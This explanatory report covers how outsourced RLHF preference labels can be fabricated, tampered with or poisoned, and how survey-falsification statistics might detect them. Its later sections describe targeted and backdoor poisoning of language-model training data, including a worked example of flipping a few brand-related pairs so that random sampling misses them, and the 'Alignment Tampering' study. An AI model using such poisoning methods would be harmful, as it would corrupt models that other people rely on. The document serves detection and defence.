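# Detecting fabricated and tampered human preference labels bought from data vendors

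## How outsourced preference labeling works

AI companies train their models partly on human comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. The record of that choice is called a preference label. The company collects thousands of these labels and uses them to train its model to give the kind of answer people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI companies commonly buy the labels from vendors such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit labelers, usually contractors, to judge model outputs.

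A lab that buys preference labels trains on records of judgments it did not witness, and some of those records may be false. A labeler may have clicked without reading, or someone may have changed the choice later. Survey researchers have long had the same problem with interviewers who fill in the questionnaires themselves, and statisticians have built tests to catch them. Whether those tests work on preference labels depends a good deal on how labs and vendors produce the labels.

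### From the order to the training run

Outsourced labeling starts with a contract between a lab and a vendor. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes the purchase from the buyer's side, says that vendors are short of labelers and give priority to customers with large budgets and influential names. It also reports that data companies have repeatedly delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. After signing, the lab and vendor agree on instructions, often a long document full of corner cases. The lab also wants labelers to compare answers from its own current model or a closely related one, because labels on other models' answers train it less well. A lab that runs the model itself can keep its own copy of every prompt and answer, but it has no independent copy of the labeler's choice unless it also runs the labeling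 interface.

The vendor then staffs the project. Katya, a pseudonymous former journalist whose story appears in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), answered an advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor's site and a webcam interview with an AI. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. So a vendor can know a lot about who its labelers are and how they work. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that hackers copied an estimated four terabytes of Mercor's data in March 2026, including passport scans, interview recordings and internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data. Katya never learned whose model she was training, and her managers spoke only of "the client".

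A vendor may hire labelers through another company. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, found that they worked for "complex webs of contractors". Google hires its raters this way, according to a Guardian article quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One outside estimate in The Nation (2025) put Google's AI workforce at up to 12,000 people across seven to ten contractors. Each additional firm adds staff who can see and perhaps edit the work, and leaves the lab one step further from knowing who did the labeling.

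The labeler opens the task and sees the prompt and two answers. In the most common format, Lambert writes, the labeler marks a point on a scale that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Ties are possible on a five-point scale but not on an eight-point one. Other projects use different formats. The worker in the first-person account *I Work in Hollywood*, for example, graded a single response from 1 to 5 and then typed a justification. The platform can store all of this along with paradata, which is data about how the label was produced, such as the time taken and the device used. These records can't show whether the labeler thought about the answers, and working conditions give some reason to doubt it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed workers, and more than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short for accurate work.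 Of all respondents, 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and the median wage was $15 an hour.

The labeler's work usually goes to a reviewer. Katya's finished tasks went to other workers for the next step, and in *I Work in Hollywood* one project manager supervised about ten "team leaders" and "data managers". *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) notes that platforms also mix in tasks with known answers and keep a trust score for each labeler. Reviewers who can correct labels can also tamper with them, as can data managers with database access. Published accounts name these roles but do not describe their permissions, so readers must mostly infer who could alter a label at a given vendor. Labelers also come and go quickly. One labeler, in a first-person piece on Longreads, worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April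 2026, so no platform had more than part of that person's record.

The vendor delivers in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000, which Lambert considers small. Both sides treat the first batches as calibration, and the lab expects to throw out a larger share of them. It hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The data arrives as a file with one row per comparison, and this file is probably the easiest place to make a change. A label flip, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers, leaves both texts unchanged, so the lab could not detect it by comparing the file with its own copies of the prompts and answers.

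The lab's engineers convert the file for training, and they too could alter it, deliberately or through a bug in a script. The conversion usually reduces the scale to a choice between two answers, which discards how strongly the labeler preferred one. Some labels are never used for training. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth probably goes unused, and Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

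### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

After conversion, a label is a preference pair consisting of a prompt, the answer the labeler chose and the answer the labeler rejected. "Chosen" means only that the labeler preferred that answer to the other one. A model can learn from the comparison even if both answers are right or both are wrong. The three texts don't show who made the choice or whether anyone made it.

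To learn from pairs, a lab needs an assumption about how quality turns into choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each answer has a score, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

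For a difference of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368, and 1/1.368 gives 0.731, so people prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The absolute level of the scores has no effect. Disagreement is normal under this model, since more than a quarter of sincere choices go to the lower-scoring answer when the difference is 1.

A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores from the labels. It scores both answers in a pair, and training computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Duan and colleagues use this loss for image generators, which learn from the same kind of pair. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. If the network already scores one answer 1 point above the other, a label that agrees produces a loss of 0.31, and a flipped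 label produces a loss of 1.31. The first label pushes on the score gap with a strength of 0.27 and the second with 0.73, so a label that contradicts the network pushes nearly three times as hard as one that confirms it. Once the reward model has learned from enough pairs, it scores new answers from the main model, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A mistake in the reward model can therefore affect the main model's answers to prompts that no labeler saw.

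Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It keeps the logistic loss but replaces the learned score with the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the main model and its probability under a frozen copy from before training, multiplied by a constant. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Each label, true or false, affects the main model directly, and the lab has no separate scorer to inspect.

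### Why checking is hard

Some comparisons have a known correct answer. In mathematics, Lambert points out, a lab can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Much of what labs pay people to compare has no such answer, for instance which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder. A checker can then ask a second labeler, but honest labelers disagree. The Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a labeler picks the higher-scoring answer, can be used to estimate how often. If two labelers each pick that answer with probability 73%, independently, they agree on 0.73² + 0.27² of the pairs, or about 61%, compared with 50% if both chose at random.

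The share of items on which two labelers match is their raw agreement. It can mislead when one option wins most of the time, because two careless labelers who both favor that option will match often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each labeler uses each option, and divides by the most that was left to gain:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

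A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows kappa for two hypothetical batches of 100 pairs, with the split votes divided evenly between the two directions.

| Batch | Both chose A | Both chose B | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B win equally often | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| A nearly always wins | 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 |

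*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a result close to the second row, though for a different kind of annotation task. Domain experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the items they reviewed were correct. The low kappa is therefore poor evidence of careless work. Preference data can avoid this problem if the platform shuffles which answer appears as A. Chance agreement is then near 50%, and kappa for a two-way choice is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement rate.

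In recent studies of paired comparisons, agreement between labelers varied widely with the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but handles many labelers, was 0.118. The analysis kept only data that had passed two attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care replies and reached 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labelers. Explicit criteria help labelers agree. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared items along four set axes, and kappa for each pair of annotators ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. Even so, all three gave the same label on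 only 70 of 100 items.

These rates make it hard to tell an honest labeler from one who flips coins. If honest labelers match colleagues 61% of the time, a checker needs about 90 pairs that a colleague has also judged before the expected gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out noise. At the 56% of the persuasion study, the number is nearer 280. Labs pay for every duplicate judgment, so this much overlap is expensive. High agreement does not prove that honest people did the labeling, either. In *TaP* (2025), AI models that labeled 300 pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human labelers.

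### The size of the business

Mercor's figures give a sense of the scale. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of funding in November at a valuation of $20 billion and counted more than five million experts in the company's network. Far fewer work on a given day; The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts the number at 30,000 contractors, who together earn more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each. Gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, according to documents behind The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Contractors receive roughly two thirds of revenue, reports 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. That share is roughly consistent with The Star's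 figure for daily earnings, since the company's annualized revenue by June was $2 billion, or $5.5 million a day, and two thirds of that is $3.7 million.

It is unclear how much of this money buys preference labels. Mercor's contractors also write test tasks and grading criteria, and 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes demand moving from labeling toward tasks, practice environments and programs that verify results. The same article reports that ordinary single orders in China are worth millions to tens of millions of yuan (a million yuan is about $150,000). Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Headcounts for single projects are harder to find. Katya's first project had a few hundred people, and AI Productivity, a minor site, reports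 roughly 5,000 on a Mercor project named Musen.

A lab that stops trusting a vendor as large as Mercor may struggle to replace it. Foody told Lazarus that every frontier lab had expanded its business with Mercor since the March breach. Lazarus interprets this as either loyalty or a lack of alternatives at this scale. Meta looks like an exception. It suspended its work with Mercor over the breach, and 茄子 said in July that it had not resumed.

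## What makes a preference label false

A delivered preference label is a factual claim that a particular person compared two answers and preferred one of them. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on whether the label picks the better answer or is useful for training. Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the person on the record judged these two answers, whether the recorded choice matches that judgment, and whether anyone chose the label to steer the trained model.

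A preference label is fabricated if the person it is credited to never judged the answers. Someone may have invented it, copied it from a colleague or taken it from an AI model. A label is insincere if the labeler judged the answers but knowingly chose against that judgment, and it is tampered if someone changed it after the labeler gave it. A label of any of these kinds is also poisoned if someone chose it to push the model trained on it toward their own goal.

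| Kind of label | Did the person judge the answers? | Does the record match the judgment? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes | A labeler reads both answers and marks the one they prefer |
| Fabricated | No | There is no judgment to match | A labeler copies a colleague's choices |
| Insincere | Yes | No | A labeler marks the answer they think is worse |
| Tampered | Usually | Usually not | A data manager swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the file |

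A label cannot be both fabricated and insincere, because an insincere label contradicts a judgment the person made, and a fabricated label involves no judgment. Either kind can also be tampered with. If a data manager flips an invented label, it is both fabricated and tampered. If a reviewer flips an insincere label, the record then matches what the labeler really thought, but it is still tampered because the labeler did not enter it. A label is also tampered if a reviewer corrects an obvious slip or a faulty script flips a row, and the file still shows the result as the labeler's. The reviewer should record the correction as their own judgment.

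A labeler can want to influence the model without poisoning the labels. For example, a labeler who honestly prefers answers that praise nuclear power, and hopes the model will learn to praise it, gives true labels. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better, which makes their labels both insincere and poisoned. It proves that a single such labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one method of combining different labelers' preferences. The proof relies on a constructed worst case, in which the labeler exaggerates about a feature that no labeler cares about, so it is weak evidence of how much one person could damage an ordinary dataset.

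### Honest labels that look suspicious

The US rule on scientific fraud, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024), covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". A definition of false preference labels needs the same exclusion, although it is harder to apply when there is no correct answer to check a label against.

Two labels most often conflict because labelers honestly disagree, and this disagreement tends to concentrate on particular items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Labelers may also interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each labeler may apply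 their own interpretation with perfect consistency.

A careless label can still be true. A labeler who skims two answers and picks the worse one has made a judgment, though a bad one, and the label records it. The label is fabricated if the labeler clicks without reading, although the platform may record the same few seconds in both cases.

Some people answer honestly without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random from one interview to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behavior in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. One labeler rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The labeler probably gave a number because the form required one. Each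 rating is true if the labeler read the exchange and responded to it, but together the ratings contain no information about what the labeler wants from a chatbot. Other inconsistent ratings look more like real opinions that depend on the moment. A neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and then 54 from the same labeler, who may have thought it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

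A labeler's state of mind can shift honest judgments as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained distress may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The distress could come from prompts about abuse or suicide, or from safety labeling that the same people do for the same vendor. This is a hypothesis, since the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels. Labels changed in this way would still be true, because the labeler made the judgment and the record matches it. A lab might want to know about the problem, but it would have no grounds to accuse the labeler of wrongdoing.

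### What a fraud filter would remove

Someone who invents labels will often contradict earlier ones, so a fraud filter might look for inconsistency, but it could then also flag honest labels. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar items scored by the same labeler on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. One labeler gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and a 0 to a close rewording of it.

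In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of labelers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the most inconsistent labelers therefore raised the average rating and reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

A lab that used this filter to catch fraud would have made its data stricter about harm without anyone deciding to. It would probably also have removed many honest people. Inconsistency persisted among labelers who passed attention checks, and demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it. The effect may differ in size for preference labels, since these were ratings of single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Still, the result is a good reason to treat inconsistency as a reason to investigate,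 and to compare the majority verdicts before and after removing anyone. The filter would also miss a falsifier who follows a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer, because that person is more consistent than most honest labelers.

### True labels that still mislead

The definitions apply to one label at a time, so they do not cover labels missing from a delivery. A vendor that wanted a stricter model could drop some of its more lenient labelers and call it quality control, and every label the lab received would still be true.

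The model that writes the answers can also skew the data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small language model to link an irrelevant habit, mentioning "AI", to quality. When a prompt contained "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that did not. The researchers sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, used GPT-4.1 in place of human labelers to rank them, and paired the best answer with the worst. Only the chosen answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When people judged the answers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

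Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a preference pair doesn't record the reason for the choice, so a reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the word along with the quality. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. In further tests, using such reward models to pick the best of several answers also amplified brand promotion and sexist claims.

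Despite its name, alignment tampering involves no tampered labels, so a test for false labels would not detect it. It is unclear how often it happens outside the laboratory, because Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between habit and quality into the model. When they removed the link, the habit did not spread.

### Hard cases

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a 404 Media article (Cox, 2026), a contractor who worked on models for various AI companies describes producing two kinds of false label. The contractor either chose at random, without paying attention to the answers, or chose the worst answer on purpose. The random labels are fabricated, even though about half of them will happen to pick the better answer. The deliberate ones are insincere, and also poisoned, because the contractor wanted to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted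 that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The account is a first-hand admission, but it comes from a single unnamed person.

A label made through a rented account is fabricated even if the worker judged carefully, because the account owner on record didn't make the judgment. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation of the trade in labeling accounts, a worker in Kenya says he worked on a Canadian's account for half of the earnings. He told the reporters that platforms suspend accounts for poor work. If so, the rented accounts that last are the ones whose workers are good at the job, and quality checks will tend to pass them. Location records may not help much either. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that they used residential proxies, which make a connection look as if it comes from a home in the account owner's country.

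A false credential does not by itself make a label false. A labeler who invents a chemistry degree but personally compares the answers still gives true labels. However, the vendor's description of the labeler is false, and the lab has paid for expertise it did not get.

A labeler may also ask a chatbot for a second opinion. If the labeler reads both answers and is persuaded by the chatbot, the label is true, though no longer independent of the chatbot. If the labeler is not persuaded but enters the chatbot's choice anyway, perhaps expecting reviewers to agree with it, the label is insincere. If the labeler enters the chatbot's choice without reading the answers, the label is fabricated. A vendor may forbid all three uses, so a labeler can break the rules and still give a true label. Mercor, for example, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects.

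The last case is a vendor's instruction to favor long answers. If the lab asked for this rule, labels that follow it are true because they answer the lab's question. If the vendor added the rule without telling the lab, a labeler who thinks the short answer is better but marks the long one gives an insincere label, despite having done nothing wrong. A labeler who only compares lengths has not judged the answers, so that label is fabricated. It is also poisoned if the vendor added the rule to make the model's answers longer, but not if the vendor only wanted its labelers to agree more often so that the batch would look better. Outsiders may also be able to change the instructions. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale AI documents, including project instructions, that anyone with the link could open, and outsiders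 could edit some of the files. Someone who edited an instruction could change thousands of labels without editing the label records.

### What vendors have admitted

Most public evidence about false work at vendors comes from leaked documents and former workers. The most detailed case concerns Bulba Experts, a program in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 Inc. magazine investigation that obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024. The documents describe contributors flooding the program with spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check submissions with an AI-text detector, and memos called for refusing or removing contributors from countries such as Kenya and Pakistan.

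Former workers also told Inc. that spammers often got paid, that some returned through a VPN after removal, and that nobody verified the degrees that clients required. A former queue manager recalled Scale AI assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said the documents showed that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. In effect, the company concedes that it received spam but denies delivering any. The evidence Landymore relays does not settle whether Google received any spam. It is also unclear how much of the spam was preference labels, since gibberish and invented thought processes suggest written tasks.

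There is better evidence that a trade in accounts exists. Business Insider, excerpted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Meta then removed about 40 groups and pieces of content, which partly confirms the finding, since Meta had no reason to exaggerate the problem. The same investigation cites internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

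No one knows how many labels come from traded accounts, and advertisements are a poor guide. AlgorithmWatch paid a seller $100 for an account on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and never received it. Another contact claimed to prepare ten false accounts every day, and a third complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. When asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work, Outlier did not answer directly, but said it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behavior and deactivates accounts where necessary.

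### Random, systematic and targeted errors

Random errors move the win rate in every comparison toward 50%. Suppose honest labelers pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, as in the earlier example, and a quarter of all labels are random clicks. The higher-scoring answer then wins 0.75 × 73% + 0.25 × 50% of the time, or about 67%. That is still a majority, so with enough labels a reward model can learn the right order. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 80% on RewardBench, a standard test, which was close to its score with clean labels. With only random labels it scored 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

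Random clicking is easiest to detect on easy pairs, because honest labelers disagree mostly about hard ones, while someone who doesn't read the answers does equally badly on both. When the score difference is 3, each honest labeler picks the better answer 95% of the time, so two of them agree on about 90% of pairs. A random clicker agrees with either of them on 50%.

A saboteur who always picks the answer that seems worse is easier to detect than someone who clicks at random. In the 73% example, two honest labelers agree on 61% of pairs, but the saboteur agrees with an honest colleague on only 39%. A checker would need about 22 shared pairs to detect the saboteur, compared with about 90 for a random clicker. A saboteur can hide this pattern by mixing in honest work. If they reverse half of their choices, they agree with honest colleagues 50% of the time, the same rate as a random clicker.

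Systematic errors push in one direction, so they do not average out, and collecting more labels in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate the effect for distressed labelers, and the same calculation applies to a vendor's secret rule about length. If a share f of labels is made under the distorting condition, and the condition raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. For example, if 20% of labels come from distressed people, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, its overall share rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% gives the comforting answer a score advantage of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model.

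Agreement checks are weak against this kind of error because labelers who share a bias tend to agree with one another. Counting these labelers as independent also overstates the evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with the design effect, a standard survey formula, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of a group of labelers and ρ is the correlation between their judgments. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so a workforce of 1,000 provides only as much information as about 48 independent people. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation directly for preference labelers. A shared shift would be easier to see over time and between topics, so a checker could look for choices that drift during a long session, change only on sensitive prompts, or change for many labelers at once after a new instruction.

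Targeted errors affect a small, selected part of the data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes availability poisoning, which makes a model worse in general, from targeted poisoning, which changes its behavior on particular inputs, and backdoor poisoning, which works through a hidden trigger. The contractor who chose the worst answers was attempting availability poisoning. The other two types need far fewer labels and barely change the overall statistics. For example, a dataset might contain 100,000 pairs, 400 of which compare an answer recommending a certain brand with one that does not. Honest labelers choose the brand's answer in 200 of them. If someone flips 100 of the other 200, the brand's answer wins 75% of its comparisons, while 99.9% of the dataset is unchanged. A checker who looks at the 400 brand pairs together has a good chance of noticing, but a random sample of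 1,000 labels from the whole dataset would contain only one flipped label on average.

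## How survey researchers detect invented interviews

Survey organizations have dealt with false records since at least 1945, when Leo Crespi described a "cheater problem" among polling interviewers. *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020), a report for a joint task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) and the American Statistical Association, reviews what researchers have learned since then. The crudest form of cheating is curbstoning, in which an interviewer makes up a whole interview without visiting anyone.

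### The reference distribution

The statistical methods in the AAPOR report all compare an interviewer's data with a reference distribution, a pattern that honest work shows and that a falsifier does not know or could hardly find out. Usually this is the pattern in all the other interviewers' answers. Interviewers don't normally see their colleagues' data, so a falsifier has to guess what those data look like. Even a falsifier with access to the whole file would find it hard to match all of its properties at once.

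Averages are the easiest property of real data for a fabricator to match. In a 1981 experiment that DeMatteis and colleagues describe, James Inciardi had experienced drug-survey interviewers make up data without telling them why. On the four questions he analyzed, the invented averages were close to the real ones, but the invented answers varied less. Inciardi had predicted this, on the theory that experienced interviewers form a stereotype of the people they interview. If they invent that typical person repeatedly, the average comes out about right, but the data lack the unusual people found in real samples.

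Relations between answers are harder still to guess. A questionnaire with 20 questions has 20 averages but 190 pairs of questions whose answers may be related. In a 2017 experiment by Uta Landrock, 78 student interviewers first conducted about nine real interviews each, then invented interviews for people they knew only from a few social and demographic facts. The invented averages and proportions were again close to the real ones, but the invented data did worse in statistical models that test whether answers depend on one another as social science predicts. The respondents were also students, so the interviewers were guessing about people like themselves. Averages may be harder to guess for a less familiar population.

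A checker can use this weakness by comparing answers within groups. In a US survey of drug use, researchers compared each interviewer's results with the usual rates for people of the same age, sex and Hispanic status. Among ten interviewers, three known falsifiers deviated the most from those rates.

Comparing an interviewer's data with colleagues' data works well only if most colleagues are honest and their respondents are comparable. Interviewers often work in one area each, so an honest interviewer in an unusual neighborhood can look suspicious. Randomly assigning respondents to interviewers would solve this problem, but it is rarely practical when interviewers have to travel. Statistical models can adjust for known differences between respondents instead.

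A checker can also create a reference to compare answers against. *Detecting Interviewer Falsification in Surveys* (Schwanhäuser, 2024) describes adding invented titles to a list of magazines and asking respondents which ones they know. A falsifier who ticks titles at random should claim to know more of the fake ones than a real respondent would. In another method, trainers gave interviewers a wrong answer to a knowledge question, then looked for interviewers whose respondents gave that answer unusually often. For online surveys, where the suspects are the respondents themselves, SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* describes taking the reference from a separate random sample of the population.

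### Signs of an invented interview

Researchers apply the principle by calculating falsification indicators for each interviewer. These are numbers that tend to differ between real and invented interviews. Most are based on the assumption that a falsifier wants to earn the fee with as little work as possible and without getting caught. The table lists nine indicators used in *How to Catch a Falsifier* (Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova, 2022).

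| Indicator | Expected in invented interviews | Assumed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Shorter | The falsifier doesn't read questions aloud or wait for answers |
| Middle answers on rating scales | More | Moderate answers seldom contradict one another |
| Spread of answers | Smaller | The falsifier relies on a stereotype |
| Answers that lead to follow-up questions | Fewer | Each follow-up is another answer to invent |
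| Closed questions left unanswered | Fewer | A complete questionnaire attracts less attention |
| "Other, please specify" | Fewer | The falsifier would have to write something plausible |
| Round numbers | Fewer | Real people round to save effort, and a falsifier just picks a number |
| First options in a list | More | The falsifier reads the list, while respondents hear it |
| Phone numbers and email addresses | Fewer | A supervisor could use them to check |

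Avoiding follow-up questions can have a large effect. In a German survey of job vacancies, two interviewers used the question about a firm's number of vacancies to shorten their interviews, which considerably distorted a key statistic of the survey.

The assumptions about behavior do not hold for every falsifier. Schwanhäuser warns that some leave more questions unanswered than honest interviewers do, or give more round numbers. A falsifier who knows about the time records could also leave each questionnaire open for an hour, although this would lose some of the time saved by cheating.

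### Benford's law

One indicator has a reference distribution that comes from mathematics. Benford's law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers, such as incomes. The probability that the first digit is d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for a first digit of 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. Growth can help explain the pattern. An income has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but rise by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so a growing income spends much longer with a first digit of 1 than 9. Someone inventing numbers may assume that all nine digits are equally common, at about 11% each.

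To test an interviewer, the checker adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected shares:

χ² = n × Σ (observed share − Benford share)² / Benford share

Here n is the number of interviews, each supplying one number, and the sum runs over the nine possible first digits. If an interviewer invents 100 incomes whose first digits are equally common, χ² is about 40. If the incomes followed the law, χ² would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. Because χ² grows with n, even a small departure from the law can produce a large χ² when an interviewer has done many interviews. Some researchers therefore use a version that compares interviewers with one another.

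Benford's law often doesn't fit even data that seem suited to it. DeMatteis and colleagues cite a study of 230 datasets chosen because they seemed likely to follow the law, of which only 29 did. The numbers should be positive and raw, with no built-in maximum, a single peak and a long tail of high values. Real survey answers may also depart from the law because people round numbers and one interviewer's respondents may all have similar incomes. A checker can avoid some of these problems by comparing an interviewer's first digits with those recorded by other interviewers instead of with the Benford shares. In data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, where researchers already knew which interviews were fake, Benford's law identified many of the falsifiers.

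### Three falsifiers among 98 interviewers

Schwanhäuser and colleagues used a 2016 survey of refugees in Germany, an unusually good test case because interviewer fraud had been confirmed. Its 98 interviewers delivered 4,816 individual interviews and 3,554 shorter household interviews. A routine check led to one interviewer who had invented all 289 of their individual interviews. Further investigation confirmed two more falsifiers, who had delivered 46 and 16. Together the three delivered 351, or 7.3% of all individual interviews. The two with smaller workloads started inventing whole interviews only in the second half of the fieldwork, so some of the 351 are real.

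The researchers calculated 32 indicators, 21 from the person interviews and 11 from the household interviews, and combined them into a single score for each interviewer, which they call the meta-indicator. It takes four steps:

1. Average each indicator over all of an interviewer's interviews.
2. Standardize each average. Subtract the mean across all interviewers and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the interviewers differ. Reverse the sign where necessary, so that a positive value is always the suspicious direction.
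3. Add up the 32 standardized values.
4. Flag every interviewer whose sum is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average sum. A flag is a reason to investigate and does not prove fraud.

Suppose interviews last 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes between interviewers. An interviewer who averages 40 minutes scores −2, and the sign is reversed to give +2 because short interviews are suspicious. The sum can also expose someone who is only slightly unusual on each indicator. A score of 0.5 on one indicator means very little, but 0.5 on all 32 adds up to 16. If the indicators were independent, the sum would have a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7, and 16 would be 2.8 standard deviations above average. In practice, 16 is less unusual than that because many of the indicators overlap.

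With a threshold of 2 standard deviations, the meta-indicator flagged all three falsifiers and two honest interviewers who had each done fewer than five interviews. A threshold of 1.75 gave the same result, but at 2.25 the indicator missed two of the falsifiers, including the one who had invented 289 interviews.

The published results table gives a miss rate of 40% at the 2.25 threshold, but missing two of the three falsifiers is a miss rate of 67%. The table's accuracy of 95.9% and kappa of 0.31 at this threshold match two missed falsifiers and two wrongly flagged interviewers, so the 40% looks like a mistake, perhaps from dividing by the five interviewers flagged at the lower thresholds. Because only three of the 98 interviewers were falsifiers, a checker who flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 96.9%.

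The result at 2 standard deviations is fragile too. Removing any one of several indicators, such as the one for rounding in the person interviews, left the most prolific falsifier unflagged. At 1.75, all three falsifiers stayed flagged whichever indicator the researchers removed, and no additional honest interviewers were flagged. Schwanhäuser and colleagues recommend a lenient threshold, which makes sense if the next step is to phone a respondent rather than dismiss the interviewer.

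Small workloads probably explain part of the problem. At 2.25, the three interviewers still flagged were the falsifier with 16 person interviews and the two honest interviewers with fewer than five. The formula treats averages over four and 289 interviews as equally reliable, although chance moves the average over four about 8.5 times as much. A checker could correct for this, or wait until an interviewer has done more interviews.

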